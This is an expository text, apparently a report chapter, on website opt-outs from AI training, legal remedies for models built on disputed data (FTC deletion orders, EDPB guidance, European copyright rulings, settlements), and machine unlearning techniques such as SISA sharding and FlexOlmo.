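Most of the Czech and Slovak defaults came from Shoptet, a platform for online shops. Between August and September 2026, Shoptet began adding a line allowing search engines but not AI training to its shops' robots.txt files. Owners can change the setting, but 60% of its Czech shops had this line and only about 1% had one allowing every use. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would have been 0.84%.

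Site owners seldom opt out when they have to do it themselves. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web pages for other sites, offers a ready-made robots.txt that refuses AI crawlers. In each of the five countries, at most 2.1% of the sites it serves had switched it on. The website builder Squarespace has a similar setting, which 0.19% of its sites had switched on.

These figures come from lists of sites that Common Crawl had recorded, so they leave out many sites that block it. In a random sample of Slovak domains, 4.3% of sites opted out, compared with 2.9% on the Slovak list, and defaults made up a smaller share of the opt-outs.

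Shoptet's change would complicate repeating Apertus's procedure today. The line Shoptet added states how others may use the content but does not block any crawler by name, so a filter that checked only for blocked crawlers would miss most Czech opt-outs. If the filter did recognise the line, one software update in 2026 would remove pages that thousands of shops had published over the previous decade, though many of their owners may never have seen the setting.

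An opt-out set by default is weak evidence of what a site's owner wants, particularly for pages they wrote years before the default existed. But a missing opt-out is no better as evidence of consent, since many owners never considered opting out. The owner also may not hold the rights to what is on the site. For example, a photographer whose pictures appear on an agency's website depends on the agency's robots.txt to opt out. Removing the pages seems safer while the measured loss is so small, though a developer working in a small language might lose a lot of text because of one company's decision.

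Opt-out signals can also expire. Kessler (2026) reports in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that on 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each promised to honour a shared robots.txt instruction against AI training, and that an Anthropic engineer said the company had begun building support for it. Microsoft already accepted two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as opt-outs. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that sites using those tags will lose that protection on 1 March 2027 unless they switch.

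An owner who added one of those tags and then stopped maintaining the site will probably not switch to the shared instruction. A filter that read only the newest signals would then treat that owner as willing, so retroactive filtering needs a record of earlier opt-outs as well as the latest ones. The shared instruction does suit old data better than a crawler block in one way. TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* describes it as governing how companies use content, rather than whether their crawlers can reach it. A company could therefore check it again before each training run, even for pages it collected years earlier.

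### Asking for permission first

Arborelia's objection to The Stack, that copyright requires permission first, also applies to web opt-outs. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection and adds that opting out puts the burden on creators, who can't find every copy of their work or refuse every AI system separately. Creators often don't control the robots.txt file of the site where their work appears, and they have to trust developers to obey it. An opt-out also comes too late once a model has been trained on the work.

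Apertus's filter handles old pages but does little about the other problems. For example, republished copies of New York Times articles stayed in the training data even though the newspaper had opted out.

Hutiri and colleagues, who work for Sony's AI research company, would rather exclude every work by default. Their main proposal is to check for permission when somebody uses a model. A musician might allow some uses of their songs and forbid others, and software would check each request against those conditions. This offers more choice than a yes or no to training. But it controls what a model produces and does not remove old pages from the training data, so a creator who objects to training would still need a separate opt-in for it.

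The main objection to opt-in for training is that it would leave very little of the web to train on. Kempf wrote to VLC's contributors personally about code they had written themselves, and only a quarter agreed within days. Most websites have no comparable list of authors. Lawenda's figures suggest that few owners would act unprompted. If they opted in as rarely as they opt out, about 2% of sites would take part, whereas Apertus, which applied opt-outs, kept 92% of its English tokens. Payment might persuade more owners, but it would also favour the developers with the most money.

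The small losses that Fan and colleagues measured don't refute this objection. Their models lost little without the large publishers because they still trained on millions of smaller sites, most of which would disappear under opt-in. The size of the loss also doesn't settle who is right about permission, because if using the work without asking is wrong, it is still wrong when asking is expensive. The figures mainly show that an opt-in rule would change AI training far more than retroactive opt-outs do.

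### Whether the opt-out must come before the copy

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy works they can lawfully access in order to do text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. This permission does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved that use, for example by machine-readable means for online content. The directive sets no deadline for doing so.

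Suppose the footpath group opts out in January 2025 and three developers have used Common Crawl's 2016 copy of its pages:

| Developer | Downloads the old crawl | Trains a model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2020 | 2021 |
| B | 2020 | 2026 |
| C | 2026 | 2026 |

A has the strongest position because A had finished copying and training before the group objected. Judging A by a later opt-out would make lawful conduct retroactively unlawful. Hungary's version of the rule supports this reading, since it requires objections to be made in advance.

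C has the weakest case. The permission in Article 4 covers acts of copying and depends on whether the rights holder has reserved the use. C made a new copy of the ten-year-old pages after the group had opted out. C might reply that the archive's copy had no opt-out attached, but it could have checked the group's current robots.txt, as the Apertus team did for its sites.

Article 4 allows developers to keep their copies for as long as text and data mining requires, so B can argue that the permission from 2020 still holds. The group can answer that preparing the data and training the model involve further copies, and that B made those after the opt-out. The result may depend on whether a court treats B's work as one continuous use or looks at each copy separately, which no court seems to have decided.

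Courts have not agreed on whether Article 4 covers training. A Munich court held that Germany's version covers the copies a developer makes while building a dataset, but not those made in training, according to the summary in Bavaria's legal database, Gesetze Bayern (2025). Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a different view on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the chatbot Gemini. He considers training usually lawful under Article 4 if the developer had lawful access and respected opt-outs, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten*.

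Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid way to opt out. The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. They have not set a date for their judgment, and they might not rule on training at all. Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible because nobody had shown that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles.

Szpunar also thought that a notice in a site's terms of use might count, provided that current crawlers can reliably interpret it. No crawler in 2016 could have reliably interpreted a sentence such as "We do not permit automated analysis of these pages", but a language model can today. The same sentence might therefore prohibit a copy made in 2026 but have no effect on one made in 2016.

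German courts have considered such a notice in *Kneschke v LAION*, in which the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying a picture from an agency's website while building its dataset. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION under both the research exception and the general one. heise online's *AI Training* reports that the court considered a plain-language reservation insufficient. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which will rule on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). That ruling could clarify what form an opt-out must take, but it might not settle the question of later opt-outs.

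It is also unclear whether blocking a few crawlers is enough to opt out. Lawenda cites an Amsterdam court that found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. Apertus removed sites that had blocked just one, so its filter went further than that ruling would require.

The EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect opt-outs. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Its measure on opt-outs covers web crawling but leaves open how providers should treat pages they already hold. Lawenda notes that following the code does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, and that opt-outs in other suitable forms remain valid alongside robots.txt. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted formats from December 2025 to January 2026 but had not published the list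 by October.

Until a court decides the question of timing, B and C can avoid most of the risk by filtering their old data before they train. At the scale Fan and colleagues tested, filtering would have little effect on their models' performance. A cannot do the same because it has already trained its model on the pages.

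## What courts and regulators order for models built on disputed data

Developer A finished training before the footpath group opted out, so it can now act on the objection only by changing or withdrawing its model. Courts and regulators have begun to decide when a developer must do that. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has made several companies destroy the data and the models built from it. A settlement with authors requires Anthropic to destroy pirated files but not models. Two song-generator companies have agreed with record companies to replace their models. An English court did not require any change to the data or the model in the case before it.

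### Destroying the data and the model

Disgorgement normally means giving up profits made by breaking the law. Algorithmic disgorgement instead requires a company to destroy the models or algorithms it built from unlawfully obtained data.

The FTC's order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, is an early example. According to the FTC, the company told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but then turned it on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union and gave them no way to switch it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, after promising to delete them. Millar and Marshall add that between 2017 and 2019 Everalbum allegedly combined users' photos with millions from public sources and used the result to develop face recognition services that it sold to businesses.

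Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete:

- the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts
- all data developed from the images of users who had not consented to face recognition
- any face recognition models or algorithms developed from users' photos or videos without their explicit consent

The second item includes face embeddings, lists of numbers that describe a face well enough for software to recognise it. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have kept recognising the people in them.

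Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the Everalbum order a "course correction". *FTC proposes precedent-setting face recognition settlement*, from the advocacy group World Privacy Forum, quotes his complaint that the agency had previously let companies keep technology that owed much of its value to "ill-gotten data". Everalbum had to report on its compliance after a year. The FTC agreed to make that report public at the World Privacy Forum's request, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*.

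A year later the FTC applied the remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. They had marketed a weight loss app to children as young as eight, and the FTC alleged that they had collected the children's data without parental permission. The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the data of any child whose parents had not received notice and given consent.

They also had to destroy "Affected Work Product", which the order defined as models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" from children's personal information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that nobody had identified any such model, and that the FTC had not accused the companies of training one. The companies may therefore have destroyed no models. But "in part" sets no minimum, so a company that had trained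 a model on data from a million adults and one child would have had to destroy it.

To show compliance, WW and Kurbo had to state how many accounts they had notified, confirm that they had destroyed data from accounts without consent, and swear under penalty of perjury that they had destroyed any affected models. A sworn statement gives a company a strong reason to be honest, but it is reliable only if the company knows which data went into which model. A company with poor provenance records would have to destroy every model that might be affected or risk swearing to something false. A commentator named Winters predicted in CyberScoop that companies would delete an "overinclusive" set of algorithms.

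The FTC later used the remedy against other kinds of business. Locke Lord (2024) describes orders against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face data, X-Mode over location data and Avast over browsing data. Each order covered AI tools or models built from the data.

Some later orders also cover copies that the company has passed on. Mobilewalla, a data broker, bought records of where people's phones had been and sold them sorted into groups such as pregnant women and Hispanic churchgoers. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) says that the company must delete its old location data and any work product made from it, and instruct its customers to delete the data too. It may keep data if it has a record of people's consent, or if it makes the data anonymous or otherwise harmless.

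### What the FTC has ordered since 2025

The FTC took the same approach in January 2025, when it voted 5–0 to finalise an order against another location broker, Gravy Analytics (FTC, 2025). According to Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers over Sensitive Location Data*, that month's orders required the brokers to delete all historic precise location data and any data products developed from it.

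After the change of administration, the FTC became more reluctant to burden AI companies. In its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* describes how, as a result, the FTC withdrew an order against the maker of an AI writing tool.

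In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match over conduct that resembled Everalbum's. OkCupid had given a company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, in breach of its privacy policy. The FTC lists subjects on which OkCupid and Match may no longer mislead people, but it mentions no duty to delete anything.

The photos had gone to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted them. Clarifai later told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of anything, and the company was under no order to delete the models.

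The deletion came 12 years after Clarifai received the photos. The company did not say how long it had used the models, and a face recognition model from the 2010s would probably have been worth very little by 2026. Deletion still prevents further use of people's faces, but after so long it takes away hardly any of the company's benefit.

On the day the FTC announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a conference that people view deletion of data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, took this as a sign that the agency might stop ordering deletion. A comparison in the Yale Journal on Regulation offers similar evidence, finding that a 2026 order against the location broker Kochava, unlike the 2024 order against X-Mode, did not ban the use of sensitive location data or explicitly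 prohibit keeping data indefinitely.

The FTC still sometimes orders companies to delete data. Alston & Bird describe a final order, first proposed in December 2025, that requires an education technology company to delete data within 90 days. But that order covers data the company stores about people, and the agency now seems less willing to make companies destroy what they have built from such data.

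### When a European regulator can have a model erased

European data protection law leads to a similar remedy on different grounds. The FTC has to show that a company acted unfairly or deceptively, or broke a specific law such as the one on children's data. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the first question is whether the model itself still contains personal data.

Ireland's regulator put this question to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, in September 2024. The answer came three months later in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights. The regulation therefore applies to the model unless it is anonymous, which requires two things:

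- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set is insignificant.
- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, intentionally or not, is insignificant too.

When a developer claims that its model is anonymous, regulators have to consider every means of identifying people from it that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The claim alone isn't enough, so they should also ask for evidence, such as how the developer limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resists known attacks. Some models can't be anonymous, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

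Suppose the footpath group had collected walkers' GPS tracks without a lawful basis and used them to train a model that suggests walks. The EDPB's three scenarios would apply as follows:

1. The model can still reveal where a walker lives, and the group itself runs it. If a regulator orders the group to delete the tracks, the group can't go on processing the same data inside the model. Otherwise, the effect of the unlawful start depends on the case. If the group relies on having a "legitimate interest", which it must weigh against the walkers' rights, the earlier breach counts against it.
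2. The model can still reveal this, but a hotel chain has acquired it. The chain has to make its own checks on where the data came from, and more thorough ones if the risk to walkers is greater. It can't plead ignorance if a court or regulator has already found a breach.
3. The group makes the model anonymous before anyone puts it to use. The regulation then doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful.

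If a regulator finds a breach, it can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If erasing that part is impossible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The regulator must choose a proportionate measure, considering the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of personal data, and what is technically and financially feasible. It may also take into account that the developer could remedy the breach by retraining the model.

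The opinion is more cautious than the WW order. Under the FTC's wording, one child's record would have been enough to require a model's destruction, whereas a European regulator would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. The opinion guides national regulators but does not decide any case, and national law can be stricter. Italy, for example, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

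The third scenario is good for privacy but weak as a deterrent. It gives the group a reason to remove the walkers' details from its model, which is presumably what the walkers want. But the group keeps a useful product that it could not have built lawfully. Regulators can still punish the original collection, so deterrence depends on the size of the fine.

The European Commission has since proposed relaxing the rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, that ends up in a model despite precautions. Developers would normally have to remove such data once they found it. The text quoted by Pinsent Masons makes an exception where removal would mean "re-engineering" the model. The developer would then only have to stop the data from affecting outputs or reaching other people. Large models are most likely to qualify for this exception because they cost the most to rebuild.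 IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus amendments to GDPR to facilitate AI training* argues that the proposed amendments create more problems than they solve.

### Whether a model contains copies

Copyright cases raise much the same question about what a model contains. Courts in London and Munich answered it differently within a week of each other in November 2025.

In the Munich case, the court held that the exception for text and data mining does not cover training. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI because its models could output the lyrics of nine well-known songs. The court ruled on 11 November that OpenAI had reproduced the lyrics twice, once when the model memorised them and again when the chatbot displayed them to a user (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*).

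To establish memorisation, the judges compared the lyrics in the training data with the model's answers. PwC's *LG München* reports that they ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. OpenAI's models hold only probability values spread over many weights, not a file of lyrics, but CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* and a companion article explain that the court considered this irrelevant. CMS reports that it was enough for the judges that the model could produce recognisable lyrics when prompted.

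The judges held that the exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because it permits copying for analysis, and retaining whole lyrics in a model goes beyond extracting information from them. They also held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the infringing answers.

GEMA won an injunction, a right to information and damages of an amount not yet set. The injunction does not order OpenAI to destroy a model. But if the weights contain an unlawful copy of the lyrics, a filter that stops the chatbot from reciting them addresses only the infringement in its output. OpenAI would also have to remove the lyrics from the weights, obtain a licence or stop using the model in Germany.

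The ruling is not final. Förster (2026) lists an appeal and GEMA's separate case against the song generator Suno as pending in April 2026. Förster also notes that some legal scholars agree with the court about copies in the model. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* found parts of the reasoning helpful and others unconvincing, and suggested that the EU's Court of Justice might eventually have to settle the matter.

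The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because there was no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about the generated images after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them.

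In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025, the High Court rejected Getty's claim that the Stable Diffusion model was an "infringing copy". British law forbids importing or distributing an article that is an infringing copy of a work, and Getty argued that the model was one because making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The court accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an article. But it held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and Stable Diffusion's weights had changed in response to Getty's photographs without ever storing or reproducing them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about early versions that sometimes put its watermark on their pictures. In December 2025 the judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

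The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court considered nine texts that the model could reproduce. The London court ruled on the basis that the model stored none of the photographs, and its reasoning leaves room for a different result if a claimant proves that a model has memorised particular works. The rulings would still be hard to reconcile for a model that can reproduce a work only in response to one carefully chosen prompt. That ability seems to be enough under the Munich reasoning, but a British judge might want to know whether the work is in the weights or mostly in the prompt.

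Neither ruling offers most contributors much. A model memorises only some of its training data, mainly passages that appear many times. A famous lyric is on thousands of websites, but a footpath description may be on only one. If the walkers had to show that a model could reproduce their pages, most would probably fail, even though the model had trained on every page.

### Destroying the files and keeping the model

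In *Bartz v Anthropic*, three authors sued the company for copying their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup, of a federal court in California, held that training on the books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Buying printed books and scanning them was fair use too. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, and he held that the later use in training did not excuse this.

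That ruling explains what the settlement covers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 listed works, about $3,100 each before legal fees. It also agreed to destroy, within 30 days of final judgment, the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies of them. It may keep whatever the law requires it to preserve, for example as evidence in other cases. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

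The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to destroy, retrain or alter any model. It releases the company from claims about its past use of the listed works, including past training, but gives it no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what Claude produces. They receive money but can't withdraw their books from existing models.

The settlement's list of works leaves out most of what Anthropic downloaded. The listed works are equivalent to about 7% of the seven million files, although many of those files were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a timely registration with the US Copyright Office. Authors who never registered a book get nothing from the settlement but keep any claims they have.

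The settlement looks large enough to deter piracy. At $30 each, the listed books would have cost Anthropic about $14.5 million, roughly a hundredth of what it agreed to pay, and the judge would have allowed it to buy and scan them. The settlement does much less to discourage training without permission, because the court found that lawful.

### Replacing a model by agreement

Universal, Sony and Warner control much of the world's recorded music, and any licensed song generator needs their catalogs, so they had more bargaining power than most authors. In 2024 they sued Suno and Udio, whose models generate complete songs from written requests, for training on their recordings.

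Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. The companies announced a new service for 2026, with a model trained on authorised and licensed music. Until then, Udio would keep its existing service running but stop users from exporting songs. Customers who had paid for downloads protested, and Udio gave them 48 hours to download their songs. Warner settled with Udio the following month.

Warner also settled with Suno in November 2025. Suno promised licensed models in 2026 and said it would retire its current ones when the new models arrived. It also planned to limit downloads to paying users. Universal and Sony did not join that agreement.

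Both companies were still running their old models when they signed, so the agreements began as promises to replace them. A company could retire an old model but keep its weights, use them as the starting point for the new model, or train the new model on songs the old one made. The public announcements do not rule out any of this, and the contracts are confidential. A promise to delete the weights and start again, with a sworn statement like the one WW had to give, would be easier to trust.

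Even so, these agreements change more than the Anthropic settlement does. Future songs are supposed to come from a model trained on licensed data, and the companies said artists could choose whether to take part. As a result of the changes, customers lost features they had subscribed to.

### When destroying a model is worth the loss

A model's value rarely comes only from the disputed data. Everalbum built its model from its users' photos, millions of photos from public sources, and its engineers' work. An order to destroy a model also destroys the value that came from undisputed data and from engineering.

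This excess also makes the remedy a deterrent. Suppose a company could build a model worth $9.7 million from lawful data and add $300,000 to its value by including data it has no right to use. Suppose also that the company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught.

| If caught, the company loses | Expected loss | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The added value only ($300,000) | $30,000 | $300,000 |
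| The whole model ($10 million) | $1 million | $300,000 |

Cheating is profitable if the company risks losing only the added value, but not if it risks losing the whole model. A fine of more than $3 million would deter it just as well, and everyone could go on using the model. Destroying models is therefore most useful to an agency that can't impose a large enough fine, and the FTC often can't. According to The Next Web, it had no power to fine OkCupid. It could penalise WW only because a children's privacy law allowed it. European regulators can fine companies heavily, so they have less need to destroy models as a punishment.

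The deterrence argument also assumes that the company knew what it was doing. A developer who trains on 1,000 footpath pages without knowing that 30 came from a guidebook would lose the value of the other 970 under a rule like WW's. The threat could make developers check their sources more carefully, but checking won't find everything, and the smallest developers would be the least able to survive a mistake. A developer who copies by accident doesn't deserve the same response as Everalbum, which misled its users, or OkCupid, which broke its own privacy policy.

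The choice of remedy also depends on what the injured people need. A songwriter whose lyrics are in a model has lost income, and money can make up for most of that. Destroying the model would only give the songwriter a better position in the next negotiation. But a recognition system that contains someone's face can go on identifying them however much they are paid, so destruction or effective removal is much easier to justify.

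Payment is a poor remedy for authors who would have refused at any price. They object to the use itself, as did the OpenStreetMap mappers who declined the new licence. OpenStreetMap deleted those mappers' work, but Anthropic's models keep what they learned from the books. A court could respect such a refusal without destroying the rest of what a model learned if the developer could retrain without the disputed works or remove their influence from the model. The EDPB already lets regulators consider retraining when they decide what is proportionate. A regulator could set a deadline for retraining and order the model destroyed only if the developer missed it.

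## Retraining without the removed data

A developer working to such a deadline needs to know when it has removed enough. The strictest standard is exact unlearning, which means retraining all or part of a model so that the removed data had no influence on it. In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) compare training a model on everything and then removing the disputed data with training only on the remaining data from the start. The removal is exact if both procedures are equally likely to produce any given model.

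The definition compares distributions because training is partly random. It starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different weights. Suppose the footpath group trained a model on its 1,000 descriptions and must now remove the 30 copied from the guidebook. There is no single correct model trained on the other 970 to compare the result with. The publisher can't confirm the removal by inspecting the weights either, because the same weights could have come from different data. The only evidence is how the model was trained, so the publisher has to trust the group or have someone audit its code and records.

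The group also can't subtract the 30 pages' effect from the weights. Each adjustment to the weights builds on all the earlier ones, so a page that shifted the weights on the first day changed the effect of every page after it. Bourtoule and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate what the weights would have been without those pages. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem, and it automatically meets the definition because it is the second procedure.

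### What a full retraining costs

The Allen Institute for AI's largest Olmo 3 language model has 32 billion weights. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), it took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips to go from the start of training to the final evaluation. At $2 an hour for each chip, that comes to $2.75 million. *EngGPT2* (2026) puts the full training cost of a smaller project at about €500,000. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released.

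Repeating a training run takes much less computing than developing the model did. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) counts about 1.5 million chip-hours for the final runs of the whole Olmo 3 series and 6.8 million for the development work before them. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI is similar, with final runs making up about a tenth of roughly $5 billion in research computing. A developer that retrains already knows which settings work, so even if it is ordered to destroy a model, it may need to repeat only the final run, provided it can keep its code and the undisputed data.

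Frequent removals are a bigger problem. With each run taking 56 days, the Olmo cluster could retrain its model six or seven times a year, for about $18 million in total, but it would have no time for other work. A developer can avoid these extra runs by saving up the requests and leaving the data out of the next version, which it would have trained anyway. Until then, the old model stays in use. BigCode's three-year delay in updating its first dataset shows how long people may have to wait for the next version.

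### Training in pieces

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated, that makes each retraining smaller. If the footpath group wanted a model that labels walks as easy or hard, it would work like this:

1. The group divides its 1,000 pages at random into 20 shards of 50 and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange nothing, so each page influences only one of them.
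2. It divides each shard into five slices of ten pages. It trains the shard's model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on up to all five.
3. It saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, before adding each new slice.
4. To label a new walk, it runs all 20 models and takes the majority answer.

If the group has to remove a page from the fourth slice of a shard, it returns to the checkpoint saved before that slice and repeats the last two stages without the page. The other 19 models don't change. The result meets the definition of exact unlearning, although it matches a SISA model trained without the page rather than a single large model trained without it.

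Slicing saves less retraining than sharding because every removal requires repeating the last stage, which takes the longest because it uses all the shard's data. With five slices, removing a random page means repeating 73% of the shard's training on average. More slices help a little, but the average saving can never exceed a third.

The researchers tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each and compared it with retraining a single model from scratch:

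| Data | Removal requests | Speed-up | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

The ImageNet loss is severe, especially since an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per category, so each shard had only 64. SVHN has ten categories, so each shard still had about 3,000 pictures of every digit.

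Averaging the models' confidence instead of counting votes recovered about four points of accuracy on ImageNet. Starting every shard's model from weights already trained on public images helped more. In a test with ten shards on another image collection, this reduced the loss in top-five accuracy to less than one point. But SISA's guarantee does not cover those starting weights, so if the disputed image is in the public data, the developer has to retrain everything.

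These 2019 experiments used small image and shopping models. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that SISA's guarantee assumes people's removal requests don't depend on the model. That assumption fails if, for example, people ask for removal because they disliked the model's answers. The paper restores the guarantee by choosing the shards independently of one another. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) adapts SISA to remove a whole category of pictures, again with small models.

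*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, describes better ways of dividing the data and methods that retrain only small add-on components called adapters. It concludes that the basic tradeoff remains, because using more shards reduces the retraining needed for each removal but increases the number of models to train and store. The tradeoff looks worse for a language model, because a developer would have to train each model on a fraction of the text and then run all of them for every answer.

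### How many shards a few deletions hit

SISA saves most when few people ask for removal, and a short calculation shows how quickly the saving shrinks. Suppose there are S equal shards and k random deletions. One deletion misses a particular shard with probability 1 − 1/S, so all k miss it with probability (1 − 1/S)^k. The chance that at least one hits it is 1 minus that. Adding up this chance over all S shards gives the expected number that need retraining:

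S(1 − (1 − 1/S)^k)

With 20 shards, the results are:

| Random deletions | Expected shards hit | Share of the model to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Twenty deletions affect fewer than 20 shards because some fall in the same one. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many deletion requests as shards. With 20 shards, that is about 60 deletions, at which point the group would be retraining 95% of the model anyway.

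The table's figures apply when the group collects its requests and handles them together. If it dealt with 20 deletions one at a time, it would retrain 5% of the model 20 times, which is as much work as starting again. Handling them together reduces the work to 64% of that, but people's pages stay in the model for longer after they ask for them to be removed.

Real projects can get more removal requests than SISA can handle. BigCode has received over 1,700 for The Stack. Even if each covered only one file, they would almost certainly affect all of 20 shards, or about 82% of 1,000 shards. Bourtoule and colleagues expected far fewer, about one request per million items, based on how often people used the European "right to be forgotten" with Google. That rate may suit a search engine, but a licence change or court ruling can affect a large part of a dataset at once.

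### Grouping the data that may have to go

The calculation also assumes that deletions are random, whereas a new rule usually removes a set of related contributions. If the 30 guidebook pages were scattered at random across the shards, removing them would mean retraining about 79% of the footpath model. If the group had sorted its shards by writer, all 30 pages could be in the shard of the walker who copied them, and the group would retrain only 5%. If a whole shard came under a licence that turned out to be invalid, the group could delete that shard's model and retrain nothing.

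Bourtoule and colleagues modeled removal requests from three invented countries. One supplied 10% of the data, but its residents were ten times as likely to ask for removal as those of the largest country, so about half of all requests would come from there. They sorted the data by likelihood of removal and put the most likely items into a few small shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

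Sorting helps only with the kinds of removal the developer foresaw. Shards sorted by licence are little use when a regulator orders the removal of personal data, which may be in every shard. Sorting also depends on provenance, since a developer can't group a writer's pages without knowing who wrote them. The researchers also raise a concern about fairness, because people whom a system treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw, and putting their data into a few small shards could make the system treat them worse.

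Sorting the data can also make the system less accurate. If one shard contains only canal towpaths, its model will learn little else, and the other 19 models can outvote it even on canals. Sorted data works better if the system can send each question to the model trained on the relevant shard.

### FlexOlmo

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model built as a mixture of experts, a design in which some layers exist in several versions, called experts. A small component called the router selects which experts to use for each token.

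Each data owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner copies the layers that will become its expert and trains the copy on its own data, while the public weights stay frozen. Because every expert is trained to work with the same public model, the experts also work together, even though their owners never shared any data. Each owner also supplies a router entry, a list of numbers that summarises what its texts are about. A developer can later withdraw an owner's data by deleting its expert and router entry, with no further training.

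The researchers tested this with seven datasets standing in for private ones: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The finished model had 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best earlier method of combining separately trained models.

A smaller version with four datasets averaged 47.8. An ordinary mixture of experts trained on all the same data together averaged 51.5, but needed about twice as much computing. With equal computing, the ordinary model covered only half the data and scored 46.3. Keeping the data separable therefore lowers the score by up to about four points, and a developer with limited computing power might see no loss.

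To test withdrawal, the researchers removed the news expert. The model got worse at writing news and barely changed on unrelated tasks. This was an easy test, because the public model alone scored 76.0 at news writing and the full model only 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would probably lower the mathematics score far more, since the public model scored 8.2 on mathematics and the full model 48.5.

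The guarantee doesn't extend to the public model, which nobody can drop because every expert depends on it. If the owner of a web page in its training data objected, exact removal would require retraining the public model and then every expert. The researchers used a classifier to separate news from the public web text, so any news article the classifier missed is also in the public model's training data.

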